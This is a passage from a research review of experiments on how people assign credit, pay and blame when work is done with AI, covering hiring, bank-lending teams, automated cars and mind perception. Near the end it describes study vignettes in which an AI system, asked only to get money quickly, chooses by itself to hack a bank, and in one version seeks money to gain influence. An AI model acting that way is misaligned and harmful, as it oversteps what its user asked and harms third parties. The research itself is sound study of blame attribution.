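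Pay is an imperfect measure of credit, because a client may also pay less when a job takes less time. If AI halved the hours, $33 would be about 40% more per hour than $47, and the client might consider the worker well paid. Lower perceived effort would go with lower pay in that case too, so the finding about effort doesn't show whether people were judging merit or a fair price. The finding about agency is harder to explain this way, because the job may take the same time whoever has the main idea.

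Agency also affects how much pay and credit people lose when they use AI. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues report that workers who kept creative control of the core tasks recovered most of the lost pay. Robin likewise regained much of the lost credit when the model was trained on Robin's own writing. Workers who keep creative control may still hand over most of the labour, so in both cases people seem to care who the ideas came from.

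Christoph Riedl, a co-author, also advises workers to say exactly what they did, according to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*. The article describes a worker who thinks a promotion stalled because his managers kept crediting the AI. Riedl's advice carries a risk, because admitting to AI use made people seem less trustworthy in the 13 experiments summarised in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*.

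Contracts can also protect pay. The penalty shrank when an employment contract prohibited pay cuts. The contract probably didn't change how much credit participants thought the worker deserved, but made them feel less free to reduce pay accordingly. If so, salaried employees could lose as much credit as freelancers but less pay, at least until someone decides on a raise.

### Paying to destroy someone's bonus

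In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), expressing disapproval cost participants money, whereas cutting another person's pay usually costs the payer nothing and may even save money. In the first phase, British participants counted emojis in five grids, for example frogs among pieces of broccoli, and earned 20 pence for each correct answer. Some could click a button to see an LLM's solution, which was always right.

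In the second phase, 491 people from a representative British sample each received 40 pence on top of their fee. They could keep it, or spend some of it on reducing the bonus of someone from the first phase. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of the bonus, so 20 pence could eliminate a full bonus of £1, and nobody received the destroyed money. All the people whose bonuses could be cut had answered every question correctly, so poor performance could not justify a cut.

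Each participant made 13 decisions, and the researchers carried out one chosen at random. One decision concerned a person who had no access to the LLM. Six concerned people whose use of the LLM was visible, ranging from none of the five tasks to all five. The last six concerned people who had reported their own use. The table gives the average share of the bonus that participants destroyed.

| Tasks on which the person used the LLM | Use was visible | Person reported the use |
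|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus even when the target had no access to an LLM, so some people destroy money whatever the target did. They destroyed about 26 percentage points more when the target relied fully on the LLM. The average participant spent roughly 7 pence on punishing a full user, but half of the participants destroyed 20% of the bonus or less, and a minority destroyed far more.

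Destroying the bonus goes further than denying credit. The button was part of the task and its users broke no rule, so a participant who only thought these users deserved no recognition could have left the bonus alone and kept the 40 pence. Niszczota and Grützner attribute the destruction to a norm that rewards should match effort, together with people's dislike of falling behind others who gained unfairly. The second part fits the payments only loosely, because a target could earn at most £2.00 in total, while the person deciding had £2.65 before spending anything. Participants were behind only if they compared the target's £1 bonus with their own 40 pence.

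Participants' impressions of the users suggest that the effort norm was behind the punishment. Participants rated people who had relied more on the LLM as lazier and less competent, and those who saw a target as lazier destroyed more of the bonus (a correlation of 0.43). Niszczota and Grützner caution that participants may have adjusted these ratings to match how much of the bonus they had already destroyed.

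#### Suspicion of people who reported no use

People who reported that they had not used the LLM lost 11.5% of their bonus, while people whom the system had recorded as not using it lost 9.7% (first row of the table). Niszczota and Grützner had predicted this difference. Anybody who wanted to protect a bonus could claim not to have used the LLM, and participants seem to have punished some honest people because others might have lied. The order reverses for full use, where people who reported it lost slightly less than people whom the system had recorded. An admission of full use is easy to believe, since people have little to gain from making it.

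People who reported not using the LLM lost significantly more than people whose recorded use was zero, but the difference was less than 2 pence. They did not lose significantly more than people who had no access to the LLM. The experiment may even have exaggerated participants' suspicion of these reports, because nobody in the reporting group could stay silent, as most workers can, and participants saw each denial alongside admissions by others.

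By contrast, a person who reported full use lost about 21 pence more than a person who reported none. Someone who cared only about the bonus would therefore earn more by denying AI use, even after accounting for suspicion. This is consistent with *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), which found that workers relied less on AI when they expected an HR manager to rate them lower for using it.

#### How far the result reaches

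Counting emojis is an unusual task because an LLM can do all of it, so a person who pressed the button five times had contributed almost nothing. The penalty could be smaller for writing or programming. Someone who uses an LLM to draft a report, for example, still has to decide what it should argue. Niszczota and Grützner also had no condition in which people got the answers from a friend or an ordinary counting program, so participants may have been punishing people for earning money with little effort, whatever help they used.

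Coworkers can rarely take away one another's bonuses, but they can withhold help. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that employees who work with AI get less help from colleagues in competitive workplaces, because the colleagues come to see them as dependent on AI.

### Whether familiarity softens the penalty

If the penalty comes from unfamiliarity, it should fade as more people use AI, and there is some evidence for this. In the emoji experiment, participants who regularly used LLMs increased their punishment less as the target's reliance grew. General enthusiasm for technology and self-reported knowledge of LLMs made no such difference. Reif and colleagues also found that frequent AI users were less likely to see other AI users as lazy.

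But nobody assigned these participants to use AI. People who see nothing wrong with it are more likely to take it up, and they would be lenient towards other users even if experience changed nobody's mind. A study of family doctors also counts against the idea that experience makes people more lenient. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people evaluated advertisements for fictitious doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, who are presumably more used to AI. Patients may have different worries from employers, though, since a doctor's mistake could injure them.

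### Help from an AI and help from a person

Almost all the comparisons so far are between people who used AI and people who had no help, so they don't show whether the credit discount has anything to do with AI. A few experiments directly compare AI help with other help, and their results conflict.

In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) told 602 people about an author who had help with a short novel. The amount of help was low, medium or high, and it came from either a person or an AI. The more help the author had, the less participants saw the author as the novel's creator and as responsible for it. Whether the help came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to how participants rated the author.

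If about half of the participants read about each kind of helper, the sample was large enough that this null result makes a true difference of more than a third of a standard deviation unlikely. Robin lost at least 0.59 standard deviations. So if people judge novelists and bloggers alike, most of Robin's loss probably came from having help at all, not from the kind of helper.

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees at a large technology company to imagine writing a text at work with a partner. The partner was an AI system for half of them and a colleague for the rest. For each of a series of contributions, from correcting the spelling to writing the whole text, participants chose one of seven ways to divide the authorship, ranging from "You are the sole author" (scored −3) to the partner being the sole author (scored +3).

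The AI got less credit than a colleague for most of the same contributions. When the partner wrote half of the text, the colleague scored −0.16, which counts as equal authorship, and the AI scored −0.67, which counts as secondary authorship. When the partner wrote all of the text, the colleague scored 2.70, which counts as sole authorship. The AI scored 2.05, so the person who had only asked for the text still got some of the authorship.

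On this scale, any credit not given to the partner goes to the user. The employees therefore kept more credit for themselves when the help came from an AI than when it came from a person, which is the reverse of an AI-specific discount. One of them explained that a person who uses AI has to write the prompts and choose the model, and so deserves slightly more credit than someone working with a colleague. But the employees were judging their own share of the credit, and people who judge somebody else's work may be less generous to the user. The result may also reflect the sample, since nearly a third of the employees developed, designed or studied generative AI for a living.

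#### Where the missing credit goes

Formosa and colleagues also asked about the helper, and participants gave human assistants more authorship than AI assistants for the same level of support. The author lost as much credit by using an AI as by using a person, so some credit went to no one when the helper was an AI. This looks like a small achievement gap of the kind that Porsdam Mann and colleagues predicted, although the study did not ask participants to make the shares add up to a fixed total.

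Participants in both studies thought an AI deserves less credit than a person would for the same help. Where the remaining credit went depended on how the researchers asked the question. In the survey by He and colleagues, the shares of credit had to add up to a fixed total, and the credit participants did not give the AI went to the user.

Credit may also depend on how people talk about the machine. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine, Rand and Rahwan, 2020) starts with an AI-generated portrait that sold at Christie's for about $432,000. People who saw the AI as more humanlike held it more responsible for the painting. In a further experiment, the researchers described an AI either as a tool in an artist's hands or as an agent that created the work. Describing it as an agent shifted responsibility away from the artist and towards the technology's developers. A designer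 who "made a poster with AI" may thus get more credit than one whose "AI made a poster", even if they did the same thing.

#### Why pay and authorship give different answers

In their ninth study, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues compared help from AI with help from a person. On average, participants paid a graphic designer $48.60 for working alone, $35.30 (27% less) for using AI and $53.60 (about 10% more) for working with another designer.

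| Study | What participants judged | AI help compared with human help |
|---|---|---|
| Formosa and colleagues | The author's claim to a novel | No significant difference |
| He and colleagues | The division of authorship between oneself and a partner | The user keeps more with AI |
| Magni and Tang | A colleague's responsibility for a spreadsheet | Higher with AI |
| Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues | Pay for a designer | Lower with AI |
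| Reif and colleagues | An employee's competence and diligence | Lower with AI |

The payment for the pair of designers is hard to interpret as credit, because it would be odd to think a designer deserves more recognition for sharing the work on a poster than for doing all of it. Participants may have added money to pay the second designer, or assumed that two designers would work more hours in total. An AI needs no wages, so some of the $18.30 difference between human and AI help probably reflects costs.

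Reif and colleagues found that people rated AI users as lazier than employees whom a coworker had helped. Costs can't explain this difference. A likelier reason is that people assumed the AI had helped more than the coworker. Formosa's participants knew how much the assistant had done, and participants in He's study knew exactly what the partner had contributed, but a short description of an employee who "used AI" doesn't say how much the AI did. Readers might imagine a coworker answering a few questions and an AI doing the entire job, much as readers of the short stories guessed at 6 minutes of work in one case and more than two hours in the other. They would then rate the AI user as lazier because they believed this person had done less.

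If that is right, people give less credit mainly because someone had help, and they reduce it further when they overestimate what the AI did. This would also explain why workers who visibly keep the creative part recover most of their pay. But participants were asked about authorship and responsibility in the studies that found no extra penalty for AI, and about money and character in those that found one. People may well agree that a novelist helped by AI is as much the author as one helped by a friend, and still think less of the novelist for using AI.

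An experiment could separate these explanations by telling participants how many hours the user worked, what the helper contributed and what the help cost, and varying only whether the helper was a person, an AI or ordinary software. Participants would then judge how much credit the user deserves and how much to pay.

### How users misjudge their own share

Outsiders usually rely on the user to tell them what an AI contributed, and the user may not know. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) built CoTrace, a program that reconstructs who did what from a conversation transcript. It uses an LLM to break the user's goal into small requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. It then links each requirement to the messages that proposed it and those that carried it out.

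The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the kind of task, people did 75% to 89% of the work of shaping the goals, and the models did 96% to 99% of the work of carrying them out. The models' share of the shaping grew as the goals became more specific. In data analysis, the models eventually generated more requirements than the users did.

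Ten people then planned a trip with an LLM and rated their own contribution and the LLM's on a five-point scale. They rated the contributions again after seeing the CoTrace analysis of their conversation. Their ratings of how much of the execution they had done fell by an average of 1.8 points, nearly half of the scale's four-point range. Their ratings of how much they had shaped the goals rose by an average of only 0.2 points, although individual ratings moved up or down by a full point. One participant agreed with the final plan but realised they "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

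These users had mostly overestimated how much of the work they did, but on average they were about right that they had made the main decisions. This difference matters for pay because Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues found that people pay for both effort and agency.

Ten frequent AI users are too few to establish how common the error is, and their second ratings may have shifted towards the numbers simply because they had just seen them. Kim, Mindel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that participants also discussed the specific requirements and the reasons given for each link. A control group that saw a deliberately altered analysis would show how much of the change was due to the numbers alone.

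Even with better information about who did what, people can still disagree about how much credit a person deserves. In a small test, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants reviewed two students' conversations with an LLM while working on an assignment. The reviewers saw broadly the same pattern of AI use, but for one student's work, one reviewer gave a mark of 0 and the other kept the original mark of 100.

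### What these experiments leave open about blame

None of these experiments compares a good outcome with a harmful one, so none can test claim (b) as a whole. A $14 pay cut for good work done with AI doesn't show what refund the client would demand if the work were bad. The client might demand the same refund as from any other worker, a larger one because the worker should have checked the AI's output, or a smaller one because the client paid less to begin with.

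In the experiments by Reif and colleagues, AI users seemed both lazy and incompetent. These ratings do not help much either in predicting blame, because under the Path Model of blame they should have opposite effects. Apparent laziness should increase blame, since it suggests the person could have checked and didn't bother, but people who seem incompetent should be blamed less because they look less able to spot the mistake.

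Participants destroyed AI users' bonuses at their own expense. Every target had given five correct answers and harmed nobody, so participants were objecting to how the targets earned the money, not blaming them for a bad outcome. Measuring such blame would require an experiment in which the LLM sometimes gave a wrong answer and another person lost money because the user had passed it on.

Formosa and colleagues did measure responsibility, and it fell as the author got more help. If the same held for harm, heavy AI use would reduce blame, which would contradict claim (b). But the study is weak evidence for that, because it asked about a novel that nobody complained about. Participants may also have taken "responsible" to mean that the author caused the book to exist, and someone who contributes less to a text can be just as answerable for its errors. One of the employees surveyed by He and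 colleagues argued that this kind of answerability brings some credit. Even if an AI wrote the full text, a person has to submit it for publication, which "would imply some responsibility, and thus, some credit".

Experiments that measure pay could easily measure blame too. Participants would set the payment for good work done with and without AI, and the deduction for work with the same serious mistake, again done with and without AI. If claim (b) is right, they would pay less for good work when AI was used, but deduct the same amount for the mistake in both cases.

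## Experiments on who is blamed for a shared error

Suppose a bank employee and an AI system assess loan applications together, and an audit finds that the team discriminated against some applicants. Nobody can tell which of the two went wrong. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that participants held the employee more responsible when the other team member was an AI than when it was a human colleague.

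Other experiments seem to disagree with this result and with one another, but much of the conflict arises because the researchers made different comparisons. In some experiments, people blame an automated car less than the person sitting in it, and in others they blame it more than an ordinary driver.

### The bank-lending experiments

Nyilasy and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,801 people in total. In the first, participants imagined working in a bank's credit department, where they worked with either an AI system or a colleague to decide whether to approve loans and for how much. They then learned that clients had complained of discrimination and that an internal audit held the team responsible. Participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between themselves and their partner.

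The later experiments varied the error and sometimes included questions about another employee. Participants used three sliders instead of one to indicate on whom the outcome mainly depended, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. Their three answers were then averaged. In the table, 50 is an equal split and a higher number means more responsibility for the employee.

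| Experiment | Error | Employee judged | Partner is an AI | Partner is a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified financial information | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Loans that clients could not afford | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
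| 4 (601 people) | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The effect sizes run from 0.24 in the first experiment to 0.71 for the falsified information. (Nyilasy and colleagues also give the largest difference as 14.2 points in a summary table, but their effect size fits 13.2.) The seriousness of the error made no significant difference. Participants shifted responsibility towards the employee about as much for wrong file numbers, which only caused extra work for another team, as for falsified records.

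In the fourth experiment, participants who judged themselves accepted less responsibility than others gave to an employee called Jo. The gap was 8.5 points when the partner was an AI and 9.8 points when the partner was a colleague. People were therefore about as lenient towards themselves in both kinds of team. This suggests that the effect of the AI was separate from people's tendency to shift blame away from themselves, though Nyilasy and colleagues think the effect is strong enough to override that tendency.

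Participants also disagreed more when the partner was an AI. For the falsified information, the standard deviation was 23 points with an AI and 11 with a second employee. With two employees, most people left the sliders near the middle, since they could not tell the two apart. With an AI, many moved the sliders well towards the employee, but a minority probably gave the AI more than half the blame.

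### Why the human gets the larger share

The proposed explanation is that the AI seems less autonomous than the employee. People tend to hold someone less responsible for following orders than for acting freely, and they may see an AI as bound by its programming and assigned role. They then see the employee as the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision.

In the second experiment, participants also used sliders to judge which team member had more freedom, independence and choice. They rated the employee's relative autonomy 17.6 points higher when the partner was an AI. Each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with 0.30 points more responsibility, so autonomy statistically accounts for about 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point effect, leaving the other 6.8 unexplained.

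Nyilasy and colleagues tested two rival explanations. One was that employees take ownership of errors because AI threatens their self-worth. In the third experiment, however, participants with an AI partner did not feel significantly more devalued, and those who felt more devalued accepted less responsibility.

The second was mind perception, the extent to which people think something can plan and act (agency) and feel (experience). If people blame only things that seem to have minds, an AI should get less of the blame and the employee more. Participants in the fourth experiment did attribute less mind to the AI than to a colleague (about 3.6 versus 4.8 on average, on a seven-point scale), but these ratings did not significantly predict how they divided responsibility.

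The study's design favoured autonomy over mind as an explanation for how participants assigned responsibility. Participants rated both responsibility and autonomy on sliders between the same two team members, but rated mind on a separate scale that concerned only the partner. People tend to answer similar-looking questions in similar ways. Participants also rated autonomy after responsibility, so some may have called the employee more autonomous to justify the answer they had just given.

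Part of the effect may come from how blame was measured. An AI cannot lose its job or its bonus, so participants who thought the AI and the employee equally at fault could still have moved their answers towards the employee when asked about punishment. The first experiment did not include that question and found the smallest effect, but its single slider was also a less precise measure. The sliders also offered only two parties, so participants who blamed the bank's managers or the AI's developer may have chosen the employee as the only human available.

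All four experiments concern loan processing at an imaginary bank, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance. Six differences in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiments did not test how people assign credit, because no scenario described the team doing well.

### A larger share without more blame

A slider that divides blame between two parties measures only each party's share. If people blame an AI less than they would blame a colleague, the employee's share is higher with the AI even when they blame the employee equally in both cases. To tell whether people blame the employee more or only blame the AI less, researchers have to ask participants to rate each party on a separate scale.

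In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) presented stories about a car with a main driver and a secondary driver who can override the main one. Either driver can be a human or a machine. The brakes fail as the car approaches a man walking in the road. The main driver could swerve into an empty lane but stays on course, the secondary driver fails to override, and the man dies. Participants rated on separate scales how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The researchers pooled the two ratings because they did not differ significantly.

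These average ratings come from the first experiment, with 786 Americans, in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper. The last column shows the human's rating as a percentage of the sum of the two ratings. In the first row, that percentage is for the main driver.

| Main driver | Secondary driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of secondary driver | Human's share |
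|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 | 50% |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 | 59% |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 | 56% |

The human's share of the blame was 6 to 9 percentage points higher when the partner was a machine rather than another human, close to what Nyilasy and colleagues found at the bank. But the human's rating barely changed. With a machine partner, it was 4.1 points higher for a main driver (interval about 0 to 9) and 1.2 points lower for a secondary driver (interval about −6 to +3). Most of the shift in share came from the machine's rating, which was roughly 20 points lower than that of a human in the same role.

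Because nobody rated the employee separately, the bank results are compatible with no change in how much people blame the employee, and also with an increase.

Participants blamed a machine almost as much as a human when it alone was at fault. In versions where the main driver correctly stayed in an empty lane and the secondary driver swerved and killed the man, a machine that swerved got 83.9 points of blame and a human who swerved got 86.9. The machine also got more blame when both drivers were machines and made the same two mistakes, averaging 68 points. It seems to have been blamed less in the shared error because a human was also at fault. Perceived competence doesn't explain this, because participants rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent.

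The size of the benefit is unclear. When both drivers erred, people rated the human about 17 points above the machine in the first two experiments reported by Awad and colleagues. The gap was 3.6 points in the third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, and 10.7 points in the fourth. In the fifth and largest, with 2,000 people, it was only 2.6 points. People blamed the human more in every experiment, but the smaller gaps would hardly matter in practice.

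People may also blame the human with little regard for what the human could have done. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants put most of the blame on the driver even when automation had left the driver less able to step in. Participants recognised that the driver was less aware of the situation, but this did not change their judgments as the researchers had expected, even when the driver's mind had merely wandered. This result is hard to reconcile with the Path Model, in which a person less able to prevent a harm should get less blame for it. Participants may have thought that the driver had a duty to stay alert and was to blame for being less able to step in.

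### Machines and humans acting alone

People can react differently when nobody else shares the error. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave participants several short stories in which a driver makes a mistake and crashes. The driver was always a human for some participants and always an automated car for others. The first study had 198 participants and the second had 317.

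In both studies, participants blamed the automated cars more than the human drivers for the same mistakes. The differences were statistically significant but only a few points on a 100-point scale. The type of situation affected blame much more. In the second study, average blame was about 73 points per story for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones (such as having to cross a central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle), and 47 in complex ones.

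Participants in Franklin and colleagues' study thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving, which counts against the idea that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may instead hold machines to a higher standard, regardless of how well they expect machines to drive. Participants who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, which gives this suggestion a little support, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

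*Humans, machines, and double standards* found a similar bias in accident dilemmas, where people generally judged a human driver's actions more morally permissible than an automated vehicle's. One explanation it suggests is that participants can more easily imagine being the human driver, who has to decide in a split second. *Road rage against the machine*, which examines whether language models have the same bias, also reports that recent research has found that people blame machines more harshly.

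The bias is not universal. In the second experiment by Awad and colleagues, a fully automated car that failed to swerve got 75.6 points, and a human who made the same error in an ordinary car got 75.7. When the driver swerved into the man, the human got slightly more than the machine.

Findings that people blame machines more and findings that they blame machines less can both be true, although *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* presents them as contrary. The same person could blame an automated car slightly more than a human driver when each is alone, but blame the car less when it contains a human who should have stepped in. The first judgment is about the standard a machine should meet, and the second is about who was best placed to prevent a particular death.

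Neither comparison shows how using AI changes the blame a user receives. Franklin's automated cars had no user to judge, and comparing a human with a machine in the same crash doesn't show how much blame the human would have received without the machine.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

Nyilasy's participants did not seem to rely on mind perception, but other research suggests that people blame an AI more when they see more of a mind in it. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) first asked 180 people about cases based on real incidents, including photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, giving the AI 8% on average. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

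Joo then varied how humanlike the AI seemed. In the second study, some participants read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog, while others read about the same AI without a name or hobbies. In the third study, participants read about an AI that shows violent videos to a small child. Some read that it was called Tony, plays the guitar and can make intentional decisions, while others read no such description.

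| Study | How participants answered | Blame for the AI: plain → humanlike | Blame for the company: plain → humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (163 people) | Separate seven-point scales | 2.4 → 3.0 | 5.6 → 6.0 (not significant) |
| 3 (101 people) | Shares of 100% | 5.8% → 10.2% | 29.5% → 23.2% |

The humanlike description increased blame for the AI in both studies. Blame for the company fell only in the third study, where participants divided a fixed total, so blaming one party more meant blaming the others less. When participants rated each party on a separate scale, blame for the company rose slightly, if at all. Joo recommends caution because the result depends heavily on the answer format.

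The reduction in blame for the company is also statistically weak. In the third study, Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction as evidence, and got p = 0.045 for the company and p = 0.04 for the AI. The usual two-tailed tests would give about 0.09 and 0.08. So the evidence that a humanlike AI gets more blame is fairly good, but the evidence that the company gets less is poor.

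These results are hard to reconcile with the bank experiments. In Joo's first study, each extra point on the seven-point mind scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI. If the same relationship held in the bank experiments, the AI's lower mind rating would explain about 5 points of the shift towards the employee, but Nyilasy and colleagues found no sign of this. Autonomy might account for both results. Tony was described as able to make intentional decisions, which makes him sound more autonomous as well as more human, so the extra blame he received may have had little to do with humanlike details such as the guitar.

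#### The reasons people give for blaming machines

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, who also ran the bail studies, later asked people to explain their judgments. For *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), they told 1,153 people about an AI system that turns down a job applicant or gives an emergency patient low priority. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company or hospital using it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 6.

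The nature of the harm affected how much participants blamed the humans involved more than how much they blamed the AI. When the AI gave the person's gender or race as the reason for its decision, participants blamed the developer more and the organisation using the system somewhat more, but across the three studies combined they did not blame the AI more. When the patient died, blame rose most for the hospital.

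Blame for the AI depended mainly on whether people thought blaming a machine made sense. Lima and colleagues sorted 993 explanations into overlapping groups. Participants pointed to the machine's own part in the decision in 417 explanations, rejected the idea of blaming software in 174, mentioned how people had programmed the system in 443, and mentioned how people had used or supervised it in 194. Those who pointed to the machine's part gave the AI 1.8 points more blame than those who did not, while those who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it 1.4 points less.

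With these reasons included, the statistical model explained 44% of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with 3% without them. The increase is unsurprising because participants were explaining a rating they had just given, and someone who writes that software cannot be blamed will naturally have given it a low one. They may have thought of the reasons only after choosing the rating.

Participants who pointed to the machine's part did not blame the organisation using it any less, and they blamed the developer slightly more. When people can blame each party separately, blaming the AI does not seem to make them blame the humans less. Lima and colleagues also tried to make the AI seem more autonomous by saying that it had learned without explicit rules from its developer, but this barely changed how autonomous people thought it was. The study therefore can't confirm that low autonomy is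 what protects machines from blame.

### Blaming AI for one's own mistakes

People may be more eager to share the blame with a machine when they caused the harm themselves. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) tested this in three preregistered studies with 1,259 people. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that either they or someone called Alex owned a self-driving Tesla. The owner either chose an "Assertive" driving mode and the car hit a pedestrian, or chose a "Chill" mode and the car stopped in time.

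Participants rated the owner from −50 (a lot of blame) to 50 (a lot of praise), and also rated how bad or good the owner should feel. For the accident, the combined average was −32.6 when participants were the owner and −36.0 when Alex was, so they were about 3 points more lenient towards themselves. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because each group had fewer than 200 people and the standard deviations were about 20, but the later studies found the same bias.

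Participants also saw the car as slightly more able to sense and act when it was their own, rating it 3.9 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 for Alex's. Dong and Bocian treat this as a sign that people shift responsibility to an AI when it suits them, and report that participants in the second study did so too. The paper's subtitle says that people attribute responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for others'. That is too strong for the first study, in which participants saw almost as much agency in Alex's car as in their own.

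This is compatible with the finding that people take on more responsibility beside an AI than beside a colleague. Dong and Bocian compared how people judge themselves with how they judge someone else, and every story included an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues also varied whether the partner was an AI or a colleague. In the bank data, people were about as lenient towards themselves with either partner, which suggests that an AI is no better an excuse than a colleague.

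Dong and Bocian cite the credit–blame asymmetry as a reason to include good outcomes. Participants gave the owner about 15 points of praise for avoiding the accident and 33 to 36 points of blame for causing it. Unlike Earp and colleagues, Dong and Bocian measured praise and blame on one scale. Their result fits claim (a), that blame for harm exceeds credit for benefit. But the owner who was blamed had also chosen the riskier driving mode, and the study had no version with an ordinary car, so it cannot test claim (b).

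### Which comparison tests claim (b)

Claim (b) predicts that a user gets the same blame as someone who made the same mistake without AI. The table shows how close each study comes to making that comparison.

| Study | Comparison | Direction | Does it test whether the user's blame changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Human with an AI vs human with a human | Human's share is larger with an AI | Only indirectly, because it measures shares |
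| Awad and colleagues | Human vs machine in the same crash | Machine gets less blame when both err | No |
| Awad and colleagues | Human with a machine vs human with a human | Human's blame is about the same | Partly, because the human has a partner either way |
| Awad and colleagues | Human with a machine vs human alone | Human's blame is the same or slightly lower | Yes |
| Franklin and colleagues | Machine alone vs human alone | Machine gets slightly more blame | No, there is no user |
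| Joo | Humanlike AI vs plain AI | AI gets more blame | No, nobody rated a user |
| Lima and colleagues | AI, developer and user in the same case | Blaming the AI does not reduce the user's blame | No, every version has an AI |
| Dong and Bocian | Oneself vs someone else, both with an AI | People blame themselves less | No, every version has an AI |

The fourth row comes from Awad's second experiment. Some participants read that a man called Hank failed to swerve while driving an ordinary car, and he got 75.7 points. Others read that he made the same mistake in a car whose software could have overridden him but did not, and he got 72.8 points, a difference of −3.0 (interval about −7 to +1). When the car was the main driver and Hank failed to override it, he got 70.2 points, 5.5 lower than in the ordinary car (interval about −10 to −1).

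When only Hank was at fault, his blame also hardly depended on the type of car. He received 84.5 points for swerving into the man in an ordinary car and 83.1 for overriding an automated car that was driving correctly.

These results come fairly close to what claim (b) predicts about blame. They do not establish that blame stayed exactly the same, and it seems to have fallen slightly for a driver who only supervised the car. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because Awad and colleagues appear to have treated each person's two ratings as coming from different people. The ratings also combine blame with causation. Even so, the data make it unlikely that blame rose by as much as the 11 points that British participants added for Robin, or fell by as much as the 14 points seen for the driver at the junction.

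Hank's blame may have changed so little because of the AI's role. The driver at the junction had the software's advice to rely on, and Robin had text to check. Hank had neither, and saw the man in the road for himself.

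## Experiments on blame when the AI acts more independently

Robin, Hank and the driver at the junction could each have prevented the harm at the last moment. But a person who hands a task to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, may only find out afterwards what it did. These cases differ in AI autonomy, the extent to which the AI rather than the person chooses the goal and the means.

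Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the AI's autonomy in five studies with British and American participants. In their story, a man called Henry uses a popular AI system, which hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated Henry and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100 for how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen them. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

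### Who decided to hack the bank

In Study 1, Henry asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack the bank. The 50 participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and Henry 45.

Study 2 compared this harmless request with two other versions, with just over 50 people reading each. In one, a "malicious" Henry tells the AI to get the money by hacking the bank. In the other, he mentions that he needs money for a political campaign but doesn't ask the AI for anything. The AI infers that money would bring it influence and sets out to get some money.

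| What Henry did | What the AI chose | Henry's blame | AI's blame | Henry's foresight | AI's foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | Neither goal nor means | 86.7 | 47.4 | 81.0 | 51.9 |
| Asked for money | The means | 49.7 | 73.7 | 42.3 | 68.9 |
| Mentioned needing money | The goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 | 41.3 | 69.3 |

Henry got 37 points less blame when he made the harmless request than when he gave the order, and the AI got 26 points more. Like Nyilasy and colleagues, Carro and Lagnado attribute this to the AI's apparent lack of autonomy. They also cite an earlier experiment with two humans, in which people usually picked the one who carried out a harmful instruction as the main cause, whereas people picked the user when an AI carried out the instruction.

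However, Henry's conduct changes along with the AI's autonomy. He commits a serious crime in the first version and makes a vague request in the second. The Path Model predicts that this change in conduct alone would greatly reduce his blame, because he intends the crime only in the first version. Henry's foresight rating fell by 39 points, about as much as his blame.

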